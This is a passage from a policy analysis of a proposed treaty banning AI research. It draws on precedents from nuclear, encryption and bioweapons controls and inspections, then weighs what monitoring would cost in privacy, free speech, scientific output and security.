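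Even a perfect design would have been only a small part of the work of building a weapon. The team produced its design in three years with almost no equipment, but its imaginary country would also have needed a reactor and processing plants. A planning estimate in the report put their cost at $60 million, with running costs of about $10 million a year and several hundred staff.

### The centrifuge

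Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel to algorithmic progress than bomb design is. Natural uranium is less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that can fuel a simple bomb, so a weapons programme has to concentrate it. Early plants did this by pumping uranium gas through thousands of barriers, which required enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. A gas centrifuge spins the gas fast enough that the slightly heavier molecules move outwards and the lighter ones can be drawn off. Centrifuges use so little power that a small plant is much easier to hide. A more efficient training method does roughly the same for AI by reducing the computing power needed to train a model.

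Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, brought an efficient centrifuge design to the West after helping develop it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. He reproduced it at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. In 1960, the American government persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge research secret, but Zippe had already described the work in an unclassified report.

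The three European countries formed a joint company, Urenco, to enrich uranium with centrifuges. In the mid-1970s, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of its Dutch suppliers, took the designs to Pakistan. Pakistan used them to make weapons material, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The secrecy probably slowed the spread of the best designs, since Pakistan found it worthwhile to use stolen ones. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this kind of control offers limited protection, because many countries could develop simple centrifuges on their own. Nobody knows how much sooner the technology would have spread if the governments had done nothing in 1960. But even after the idea had spread, a programme still had to obtain uranium and build thousands of precise machines,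 and governments could watch for both.

### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1954, the American government put encryption on its list of munitions, along with tanks and missiles, so companies needed permission to export it. Sharing technical details with foreigners could also count as an export.

For two decades, most of the expertise was in government agencies anyway. This changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two people could communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. In 1978, three other researchers published RSA, a practical system based on the same idea. British government mathematicians had discovered both methods several years earlier. Their work stayed secret until 1997, but this did not stop academics from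 rediscovering the methods.

Export controls affected products more than mathematics. American companies often sold foreign customers weaker versions of their software, commonly with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in under two weeks. A 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. The controls therefore left many ordinary users with poor security for years, even though the stronger methods had been published.

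In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, that soon spread over the internet. Opponents of export controls printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have provided strong encryption while letting the police decode messages with a court order. It gave up on the chip in 1996 after protests from companies, scientists and civil liberties groups.

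The courts were also becoming less sympathetic to the government's export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told Bernstein to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence first. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech. In 1999, a panel of three appeal judges upheld the ruling by two votes to one. Their court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. In 2000, a different appeals court held that the constitution protects source code, siding with Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption code online for a course on computer law.

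By then, the policy was already changing. In 1996, the administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls, and in 2000 it removed most of the remaining restrictions.

Litigation was only one reason the controls failed. An encryption method needs no special material, and anyone with a computer can use it. Banks and online shops wanted strong encryption, so the controls were costing American software companies business. Foreign mathematicians could read the published papers or do the work themselves, and American export law could not stop a programmer in Finland from writing an encryption program.

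### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets government agencies have secrecy orders placed on patent applications that affect national security. These orders can forbid inventors to publish their inventions or even use them, according to Scher and colleagues. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the government has placed hundreds of orders on cryptography patents over the decades.

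The best evidence on the effects comes from an earlier programme. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US patent office had put under secrecy orders during the Second World War. Many concerned radar, electronics or synthetic materials. The office cancelled nearly all the orders when the war ended.

Gross found that the orders seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view, but also made it harder for firms to sell their inventions and for others to build on them. Affected firms moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders had ended.

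A research ban is meant to discourage later work, so this result is mildly encouraging for someone designing one. But a change in where firms file patents doesn't show that they stopped doing the research, and wartime inventors had patriotic reasons to cooperate. The orders also applied only to people who had filed for a patent. AI researchers usually publish papers or keep their methods as trade secrets, so a similar system would miss most of their work.

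### What carries over to AI

Scher and colleagues treat these laws as evidence that governments can restrict dangerous research before anyone publishes it. They model the Research Controls division on the National Nuclear Security Administration, which decides exactly what counts as Restricted Data. They also point to softer methods. The United States recruited German rocket engineers after the Second World War, which suggests to them that a state can influence researchers' work by paying them well. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed among themselves not to carry out certain genetic engineering experiments.

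Sceptics doubt that similar laws would work for AI. Nuclear secrecy had the advantage that a few facts, such as the exact amount of plutonium needed, could save a weapons programme a lot of time. Officials could easily recognise those facts, and anyone who learned them still needed conspicuous factories. AI researchers can often get a similar improvement in several ways, so hiding one method may achieve little. They also change employers often and take what they know with them.

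The three fields differ most in what people need besides the idea itself:

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | AI algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources needed to use the idea | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | AI chips, but fewer as methods improve |
| How people test the idea | Explosions, or calculations based on earlier explosions | Running the program and inviting others to break it | Running experiments, some of which have to be large |
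| Who had the expertise when controls began | Mostly government scientists | Mostly government agencies | Companies, universities and hobbyists in many countries |

Small AI experiments are much more like encryption than nuclear weapons. Dobson spent three years on a bomb design with no way to test it, while someone with a new optimiser can test it on a small model in an afternoon. Large training runs are more like nuclear weapons, because they require equipment that governments can count. This supports Scher and colleagues' emphasis on chips, and suggests that controls on published methods would be the weakest part of their treaty.

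Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that arms export rules held back the private development and use of cryptography until 1996, which probably overstates their effect. The rules weakened commercial products, but researchers outside government made the field's most important public discoveries while the rules were in force. A ban on AI research modelled on those rules might slow large companies without stopping new ideas.

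However, the failures of secrecy do not prove that a ban would fail. The Soviet Union and Pakistan wanted the bomb, and banks wanted encryption, so there was always someone with money and a strong reason to obtain the knowledge. If the United States and China both believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would want to pay for the research. Laws against publishing and funding it would then mostly have to deter private researchers, most of whom Scher and colleagues expect to obey because they want a legal job. The historical cases are weak evidence about that situation because the leading powers in them never agreed to stop seeking the knowledge themselves.

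If one of the two governments secretly changed its mind, physical limits would protect the other less with AI than with nuclear weapons. A better design can reduce the plutonium a bomb needs, but only to a few kilograms. No one knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous AI system. Scher and colleagues suspect that any minimum is far below present levels, because people learn from much less data than AI models do.

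## Have inspectors ever verified a ban on weapons research?

There is no clear case of international inspectors confirming that a country obeyed a ban on research itself. Inspectors have decades of experience counting missiles and measuring uranium, but much less checking what scientists are working on. The nearest precedents come from nuclear agreements, in which inspectors ask about research mainly because it can help them find hidden material and factories.

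### Research that states have to declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states don't divert material to weapons. Until 1991, it concentrated on the material and sites that states had declared. Its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there. According to the IAEA, discovering that programme showed that inspectors also had to look for undeclared work. In May 1997, the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol was in force in 144 states by the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

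A state that adopts the protocol has to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enriching uranium or designing reactors, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It gives the location and a general description of any such work that it funds, authorises or controls. It updates the list every May and adds its approved plans for the next ten years. The rule for private research is weaker. It covers only uranium enrichment, the reprocessing of used fuel and the processing of certain wastes, and the state has to make "every reasonable effort" to find out about this work.

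*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces this difference to objections from several governments. Germany pointed out that companies and scientific bodies planned much of the research themselves, often without registering it with the state. Japan said it couldn't guarantee that information from private firms was correct. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop the declarations for research that used no nuclear material. Under the compromise, states didn't have to declare private research on reactor design and fuel manufacture. The same compromise would ruin a ban on AI research, because private companies do most of the frontier research.

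The protocol also exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research". This is reasonable in nuclear physics, where years of engineering separate a theory from a working plant, but in AI, someone can turn a theoretical result about training into a program within days.

Inspectors have limited power to check what a state declares about its research. They are not allowed to "mechanistically or systematically" verify the declarations. To visit a research location outside a nuclear site, they normally need an unresolved question or inconsistency, and they have to let the state explain it first. They then give at least 24 hours' notice. There they can look around, measure radiation, swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material and read relevant production and shipping records. The permitted methods don't specifically include reading laboratory notebooks or computer files, although the agency's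 board can agree to further methods.

These visits can therefore reveal undeclared enriched uranium in a building, but they give inspectors little evidence of whether the scientists described their work honestly. A banned AI training experiment leaves no residue for inspectors to swab.

Many states also report poorly. *IAEA safeguards staying ahead of the game* (2019), a study by the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, found that over five years more than 30 per cent of states with a protocol in force had trouble reporting what it required. Others had never made their first declaration.

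### Reading the scientific literature

The IAEA can check some declarations without visiting a site. The agency's *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (2014) describes how its analysts read scientific papers and patents to learn what technology a country has and who works with whom. They then compare the results with the country's declarations. Analysts enter authors' names, titles and affiliations into software that looks for clusters of related work, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 43*. If a university published several papers about enrichment work that its government had not declared, the agency would have a reason to ask questions.

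Tracking published research is probably the easiest part of nuclear inspection to copy for AI. AI researchers have published so much that inspectors could map the field in detail on the day a treaty began. However, the map would go out of date if the treaty also stopped people from publishing. Nuclear inspectors can rely on publications because the research is legal and scientists want credit for it.

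### Iran and the ban on computer simulations

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers banned some research. Most of the agreement limited uranium and equipment, but its Section T covered work that could help Iran design a warhead. Iran promised not to "design, develop, acquire, or use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices", according to Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017). It also agreed not to do several kinds of explosives research, though a commission of the parties could approve some of it for other purposes. Section T had no end date.

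Section T's ban on simulations is the closest precedent for a ban on algorithmic research, because a simulation needs only a computer and people who understand the physics. But Section T contained no procedure for verifying the simulation ban and did not mention the IAEA.

In August 2017, two former inspectors, Albright and Heinonen, argued in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* that the agency had made at best a general statement about its checks, and that it needed access to Iranian military sites. A month later, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said "our tools are limited". Elsewhere in the agreement, Iran had promised to declare its activities or let inspectors in, but Amano saw no such commitment in Section T. According to Reuters' *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*, Russia argued that the agency had no authority over the section at all,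 while the agency and Western governments disagreed.

Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that the UN Security Council had given the agency this job along with the rest of the agreement. Blanc wrote that the agency believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with its powers under the Additional Protocol, and that another section of the agreement let it demand access to suspicious sites. Nobody had produced credible evidence that Iran was breaking the ban.

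Agency officials still wanted a declaration of Iran's past work and existing equipment, to use as a baseline, and a detailed technical list of the equipment that should cause concern. Blanc expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and warned that a precise list might in effect permit research just below its limits. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to choose between a vague rule that is open to dispute and an exact one that people can work around.

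Brookings saw an advantage in the breadth of Section T. Iran could not use the forbidden technologies for any purpose without the commission's approval, so any evidence of unapproved work would prove a violation, whatever Iran's intentions. Violations of a ban on AI research would rarely be so clear, because a new optimiser has many innocent uses. Even in Iran, someone had to find evidence before inspectors could demand access, and Brookings expected that evidence to come mainly from intelligence agencies.

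Outsiders had learned about this kind of research before, but late. In December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Much of its information came from other governments. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, so some computer work seems to have continued after the organised effort ended. This is a worrying precedent for detecting small AI experiments. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, before the parties had settled how to verify Section T.

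### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The worst failure involved a treaty without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and included on-site checks. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). States can consult one another about suspected violations, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the convention still has no formal inspection process.

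At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Soviet scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to try to make germs deadlier and more resistant to antibiotics. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. According to Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, many of the laboratories belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company and employed several thousand scientists and technicians.

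Other governments had some warning. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected an accident involving weapons, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists couldn't settle the question until the 1990s.

The programme's full size came out only when senior scientists defected, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention entered into force. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992.

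The Soviet case suggests that each person's yearly chance of exposing a secret project can be far lower than the 0.1 to 1 per cent assumed in the earlier examples. If 5,000 people worked in the programme from 1975 until Pasechnik left, there was one major defection in about 70,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 people would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of exposure each year. A single event is a poor basis for an estimate, and few Soviet scientists could travel abroad. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a large secret project in a closed society will soon produce a whistleblower.

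Defectors also know only part of a programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the most important decisions, and that the government's documents on the programme are still secret. A defector from an AI laboratory could describe its methods but might not know whether the government had another laboratory.

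Knowing about the programme did not end it either. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Soviet documents show he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on access, which collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

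Visitors had more success at the civilian sites. American and European programmes paid to convert these sites to peaceful work, and the staff who received the money let foreigners see what they were doing. This supports offering AI researchers legal jobs, since the funding can bring access as well as loyalty.

The Soviet Union also had no inspectors who could check whether American laboratories had stopped their biological weapons work. The United States ended its programme in 1969, but for more than a year afterwards American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that it continued in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg doubts that it changed the Soviet decision.

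### What inspectors learned in Iraq

Iraq is the best example of inspectors uncovering secret weapons research. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to let inspectors search almost anywhere.

In September 1991, inspectors in Baghdad found documents describing work on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi guards surrounded the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the documents. Inspectors could then question Iraqi scientists about particular projects and check their answers against the documents.

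The biological programme took longer to expose. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. Iraqi officials couldn't account for much of this supply, and in July 1995 they admitted making biological agents for weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling weapons with these agents and handed over more than half a million pages of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm.

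Inspectors needed four years, a defection and unusually strong legal powers to expose the research of a defeated country. Neither the United States nor China would accept inspections under such powers.

In 2002, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake when they concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. One important source, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. The inspectors who returned to Iraq in late 2002 were closer to the truth. In March 2003, the IAEA's head reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

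Part of the trouble was that Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept few records. When it later said truthfully that it had none, it couldn't prove it. A laboratory that deleted its research just before an AI treaty could likewise be unable to prove that the research was gone.

Verification was easier in South Africa. In 1993 the country announced that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and it invited inspectors to go wherever they liked. Officials had destroyed most of the papers on weapon design, but inspectors could compare the country's enriched uranium with years of production records. This gave other governments reasonable confidence that South Africa had no hidden bombs, but less assurance about who still remembered how to build one.

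### The inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent. The chemical convention's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if the treaty's council agrees.

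No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection, even against Syria, which joined in 2013 and whose forces went on using chemical weapons, according to the convention's own investigators. Other members relied on fact-finding missions instead. A government that requests a challenge inspection must publicly accuse another member, may have to reveal its intelligence, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) adds that countries tend not to use such powers against a violator backed by a great power. The right may still deter some cheating, but we can't tell how much from the absence of inspections.

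The IAEA has a similar power, called a special inspection. According to VCDNP, the agency has formally invoked it for undeclared sites only once, in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused. The agency's board declared access "essential and urgent" and reported the refusal to the Security Council, but the inspectors never got in. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty should trigger inspections automatically when monitors detect an unusual pattern of computing, so that no government has to accuse another. That could work for a large training run at a known data centre, but a small forbidden experiment would be unlikely to trigger an inspection.

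### Three inspections or seven?

Even governments willing to accept inspections can disagree about how many are enough. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the two sides needed inspections because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley argues that the Soviet offer of three a year and the American demand for seven reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than a technical calculation.

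Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose seismographs recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors visited seven at random, they would have a 53 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site. With three visits, the chance would be 27 per cent. Seven is clearly better, but governments would still have to judge whether 53 per cent is good enough.

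Some of the technical worries were real. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though how well this would work was uncertain. Opponents of a test ban assumed that it would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do and how much a country would lose if caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents treating every imaginable method of evasion as proof that nobody can verify an agreement.

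Daley also describes a cycle that could make the argument worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that the government is complying. Politicians in the rival country then demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows. Better monitoring software doesn't necessarily help, because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before formal positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and governments later used its ideas in the 1996 treaty banning all such tests. The group's work took two decades, which is too long for AI.

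A large training run of the kind Daley would monitor uses thousands of chips, which gives inspectors a particular event to ask about, as a tremor from a possible nuclear test did in 1963. Research on algorithms often produces no such event, so inspectors could be left choosing sites at random.

### What made hidden research visible

In these cases, outsiders learned about secret research from a few kinds of evidence. AI research would produce some of the same kinds, but often in a weaker form.

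| Evidence | Where it helped | What AI research would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Special materials | Bacterial nutrients in Iraq, enriched uranium in South Africa | Chip purchases, but no traces of what the chips did |
| Recognisable sites | Conspicuous nuclear plants | Large data centres, but not small clusters |
| Records | Papers in Baghdad and on the chicken farm | Code, messages and experiment logs |
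| Insiders | Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel | Researchers, for as long as projects need many of them |
| Published papers | Checks on nuclear declarations | A great deal before a ban, much less after it |

Materials gave inspectors their most useful evidence. Iraqi officials could lie about their scientists' intentions, but they had trouble explaining tonnes of missing nutrients. Chips can provide similar evidence of large AI experiments, but they are less informative. A reactor or an enrichment plant leaves a physical record of its use, while a chip that has run a forbidden experiment is exactly the same as one that has not.

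Of these conditions, AI research most fully shares the existence of records, because training models produces logs, code and saved versions almost automatically. These files are easier to hide than the crates of paper that Iraqi officials had to conceal, since a researcher can encrypt them and carry them in a pocket. But they are also easy to copy, so someone who deletes them can rarely be sure that no colleague has kept a set.

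Insiders exposed the most secret programmes, but the false claims of Curveball, an Iraqi defector, show that governments can't simply believe them. Inspectors in Iraq could check what people told them against shipping records and by visiting buildings. A small AI project might leave much less evidence to check, and a false accusation would be hard to disprove.

Inspectors would also need more expertise to interpret the evidence than nuclear and chemical inspectors do. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A ban would presumably lower the engineers' salaries, but inspection methods would still need frequent revision because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons have.

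An AI treaty could avoid one mistake made in both Iraq and Iran by requiring laboratories to declare their past research and preserve the records before the ban begins. Some laboratories would lie, as Blanc expected Iran to do, but inspectors could check these dated declarations against old papers, chip purchases and what former staff remember. Honest laboratories could use their records to support their claims.

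## What would the monitoring cost in privacy, speech, science and security?

Preserving old records would place little burden on laboratories. Most other ways of checking a research ban would require governments to learn much more about what people write, whom they talk to and how they spend their working day, and many of those people would never do forbidden research.

### Who would be watched, and how closely?

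The table lists the main measures in Scher's catalogue, roughly ordered by how much they intrude on an individual's life. Most of the numbers come from Scher and colleagues' estimates of how many AI experts there are, which vary between the hundreds who are critical to frontier AI and the roughly 70,000 at top conferences.

| Measure | People covered | What inspectors would see | Rough number of people |
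|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Anyone with something to report | Only what people choose to send | Nobody under watch |
| Records, signed statements, and reviews of plans and papers | Declared laboratories and high-risk researchers | Notes, code changes and unpublished work | 5,000 to 70,000 |
| Interviews | Researchers in or near restricted fields | Answers about their work | 5,000 to 70,000 |
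| Code review and resident auditors | Staff of declared laboratories | All code, experiment logs and daily work | About 5,000 |
| Monitoring of requests to AI models | Everyone who uses a capable model | Questions, answers and use of other software | Potentially every user |
| Device monitoring | High-risk researchers | Activity on work computers | 5,000 to 70,000 |
| Tracking of individuals | High-risk researchers | Jobs, whereabouts, payments and communications | 5,000 to 70,000, plus people close to them |
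| Searches | Suspects and the people they live or work with | Homes, files and computers | Few, if judges require evidence |
| Secured workplaces | The researchers who pose most risk | Entry records and network use, with personal devices forbidden | Hundreds to 5,000 |

Scher considers whistleblower channels minimally invasive and hard to misuse. Device monitoring is much more invasive, but it ends when a researcher leaves work. Tracking continues at home and can involve other people, since Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could question those close to a researcher. A secured workplace is the most restrictive because it controls how someone works all day. People who work on classified projects have accepted this, but most academics have not.

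The number of people monitored matters as well as how intrusive the monitoring is. Software that reads requests to a chatbot intrudes much less on each person than a house search does, but it affects everyone who uses the chatbot. Including chip research would also broaden the monitoring. Scher and colleagues count 896,000 employees at the main chip companies, though they suggest that governments could monitor the companies instead of each person.

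### Would American courts allow a ban on publishing research?

American law distinguishes between punishing people for something they have published and stopping them from publishing it. Courts presume that stopping publication, known as prior restraint, is unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this would apply to AI research. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous research, and Scher works at MIRI, so they have little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles they describe.

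Mark and Scher conclude that government classification of AI research, if enforced, would be a classic prior restraint. To defend it in court, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. This test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let The New York Times publish a secret Defense Department study. A judge did stop *The Progressive* from printing its hydrogen bomb article because he thought the danger great enough, but everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even an existential one.

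Most papers on algorithms would be especially hard to suppress under this test. A new optimiser does no damage until someone combines it with chips, data and other methods, and it may save only a fifth of the compute. A government could argue that many such papers are dangerous together, but it would be asking a court to stop a single paper.

The law probably treats publishing a method differently from running it. A paper that explains a training method is speech, and its protection is strongest if an academic wrote it. Source code is harder to classify because it both explains an idea to other programmers and instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which people write, discuss and teach, but not a model's weights, which nobody can read as an explanation.

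Since Bernstein's encryption case, courts have often upheld rules about what code does. An engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions argued that code is speech, but the court let the prosecution continue. Courts have also upheld restrictions on code that helps people make untraceable guns. They agreed that the government had a good enough reason to regulate the code, though they disagreed about whether code counts as speech.

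A limit on large training runs would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on papers. This is a difficulty for MIRI's treaty, because Article VIII also forbids teaching and publishing banned research. Publishing a method can quickly make thousands of computers more useful, but American law would probably protect the publication more strongly than one person's experiment with the method.

A licensing system might have a better chance in court. Judges accept some licences for speech if the rules are clear, officials decide quickly, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. Review before publication could meet these conditions, but Article VIII would need rewriting because its definitions are vague and it gives researchers no right to appeal to a court.

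Mark and Scher also discuss a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against helping terrorist groups. The law stopped a charity from teaching such groups about conflict resolution, and the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. This precedent could help the government control the release of dangerous models. It offers less support for a research ban, because the law covered help to particular groups, while a ban would stop researchers from publishing to anyone.

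The Constitution limits what treaties can do inside the United States, so signing one would not protect restrictions on publishing from legal challenge. If a court struck them down, the American government could be unable to comply with the treaty while China was still complying.

### What suspicion does to researchers

A research ban is meant to stop some research, so the harm to science is the permitted work that people abandon because they fear suspicion. The closest evidence comes from American efforts to find hidden links between scientists and China. In 2018, the Justice Department began the China Initiative to stop economic espionage, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began investigating grant holders.

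*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the China Initiative openly investigated about 150 academics and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Those charged included Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid of conducting research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. These figures are probably too high for all researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, because frightened researchers had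 more reason to answer. Many respondents also feared anti-Asian violence, which a change in research policy would not have ended.

Publication records are better evidence because they show what researchers did. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had collaborated with scientists in China to 78,086 who had collaborated with scientists in other foreign countries. It measured how the gap between the two groups changed after the NIH investigations began, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them. The scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1 per cent fewer papers than expected, and citations of their work fell by 10.1 per cent.

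The disclosed NIH cases involved only 214 scientists, or 0.6 per cent of the group with links to China, so most of the loss must have come from people who were not under investigation. In interviews, some scientists said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese colleagues. The pandemic could explain part of the later decline, but the gap had begun to change in 2019.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered more fields. It matched 6,926 scientists who had often worked with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists who had not. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the second. If AI monitoring had the same effect on 70,000 researchers,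 about 2,100 more of them would stop publishing.

That calculation is very rough. The study measured the effect of political tension in general, and some AI researchers would stop publishing because the ban had outlawed their work. But the China Initiative investigated only a small number of people, while a research ban could involve regular checks on a whole profession, so the effect on permitted research could be larger.

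Li and colleagues also found that scientists could protect some of their funding by changing topics. Switching did not help scientists in politically sensitive fields, those of Asian descent or those early in their careers. MIRI hopes that former AI researchers will move into work that is still legal, but these results suggest that many would struggle to find funding unless governments set money aside for them.

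Researchers of Chinese origin would be especially exposed, because both American and Chinese officials would have reasons to question them. The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to the article *Pandora's Box*.

### What inspectors could take home

Inspectors could remember a company's training methods, and those who visited a military data centre could also learn how much computing power the armed forces have and when they use it.

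The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to protect confidential information. At sensitive sites, it would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. But the treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, including monitoring data and inspection results. A French company's secrets could therefore reach the governments of the two countries with the strongest AI industries, and an American company's secrets could reach the government of China, its country's main rival in AI.

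Confidential checking could reduce this risk. Harack and colleagues propose putting verification hardware in data centres and building a shared data centre that both sides have inspected, where computers could check confidential material without showing it to people from either side. If the software reported only "yes" or "no" on whether a company's training code complied, one answer a day would reveal at most 365 bits a year, enough to store about 45 letters of text.

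A "no" could expose a company's secrets even if both sides trusted the software. A person would probably have to read the code to find out whether the company had broken the rules or the software had misunderstood harmless code. Even a short explanation, such as that the code contains a new training algorithm, would tell a rival which laboratory was worth spying on.

An interviewer or resident auditor will always learn more than a yes-or-no answer, so the human checks that governments could introduce soonest carry the greatest risk of espionage.

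### Could governments misuse these powers?

A government that can read researchers' messages, follow their movements and search their homes could use the same powers against critics. Scher warns that, without safeguards, officials could use the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues also admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse.

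Scher and colleagues reply that carrying on as now is more dangerous. If someone builds a superintelligence that obeys them, it could give them economic and military power that nobody else can match. Scher and colleagues think control would probably rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", most likely at a private company, and that those people might never have to give it up. A treaty would allow time to create institutions that could prevent this. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow powers, control by several countries and more openness.

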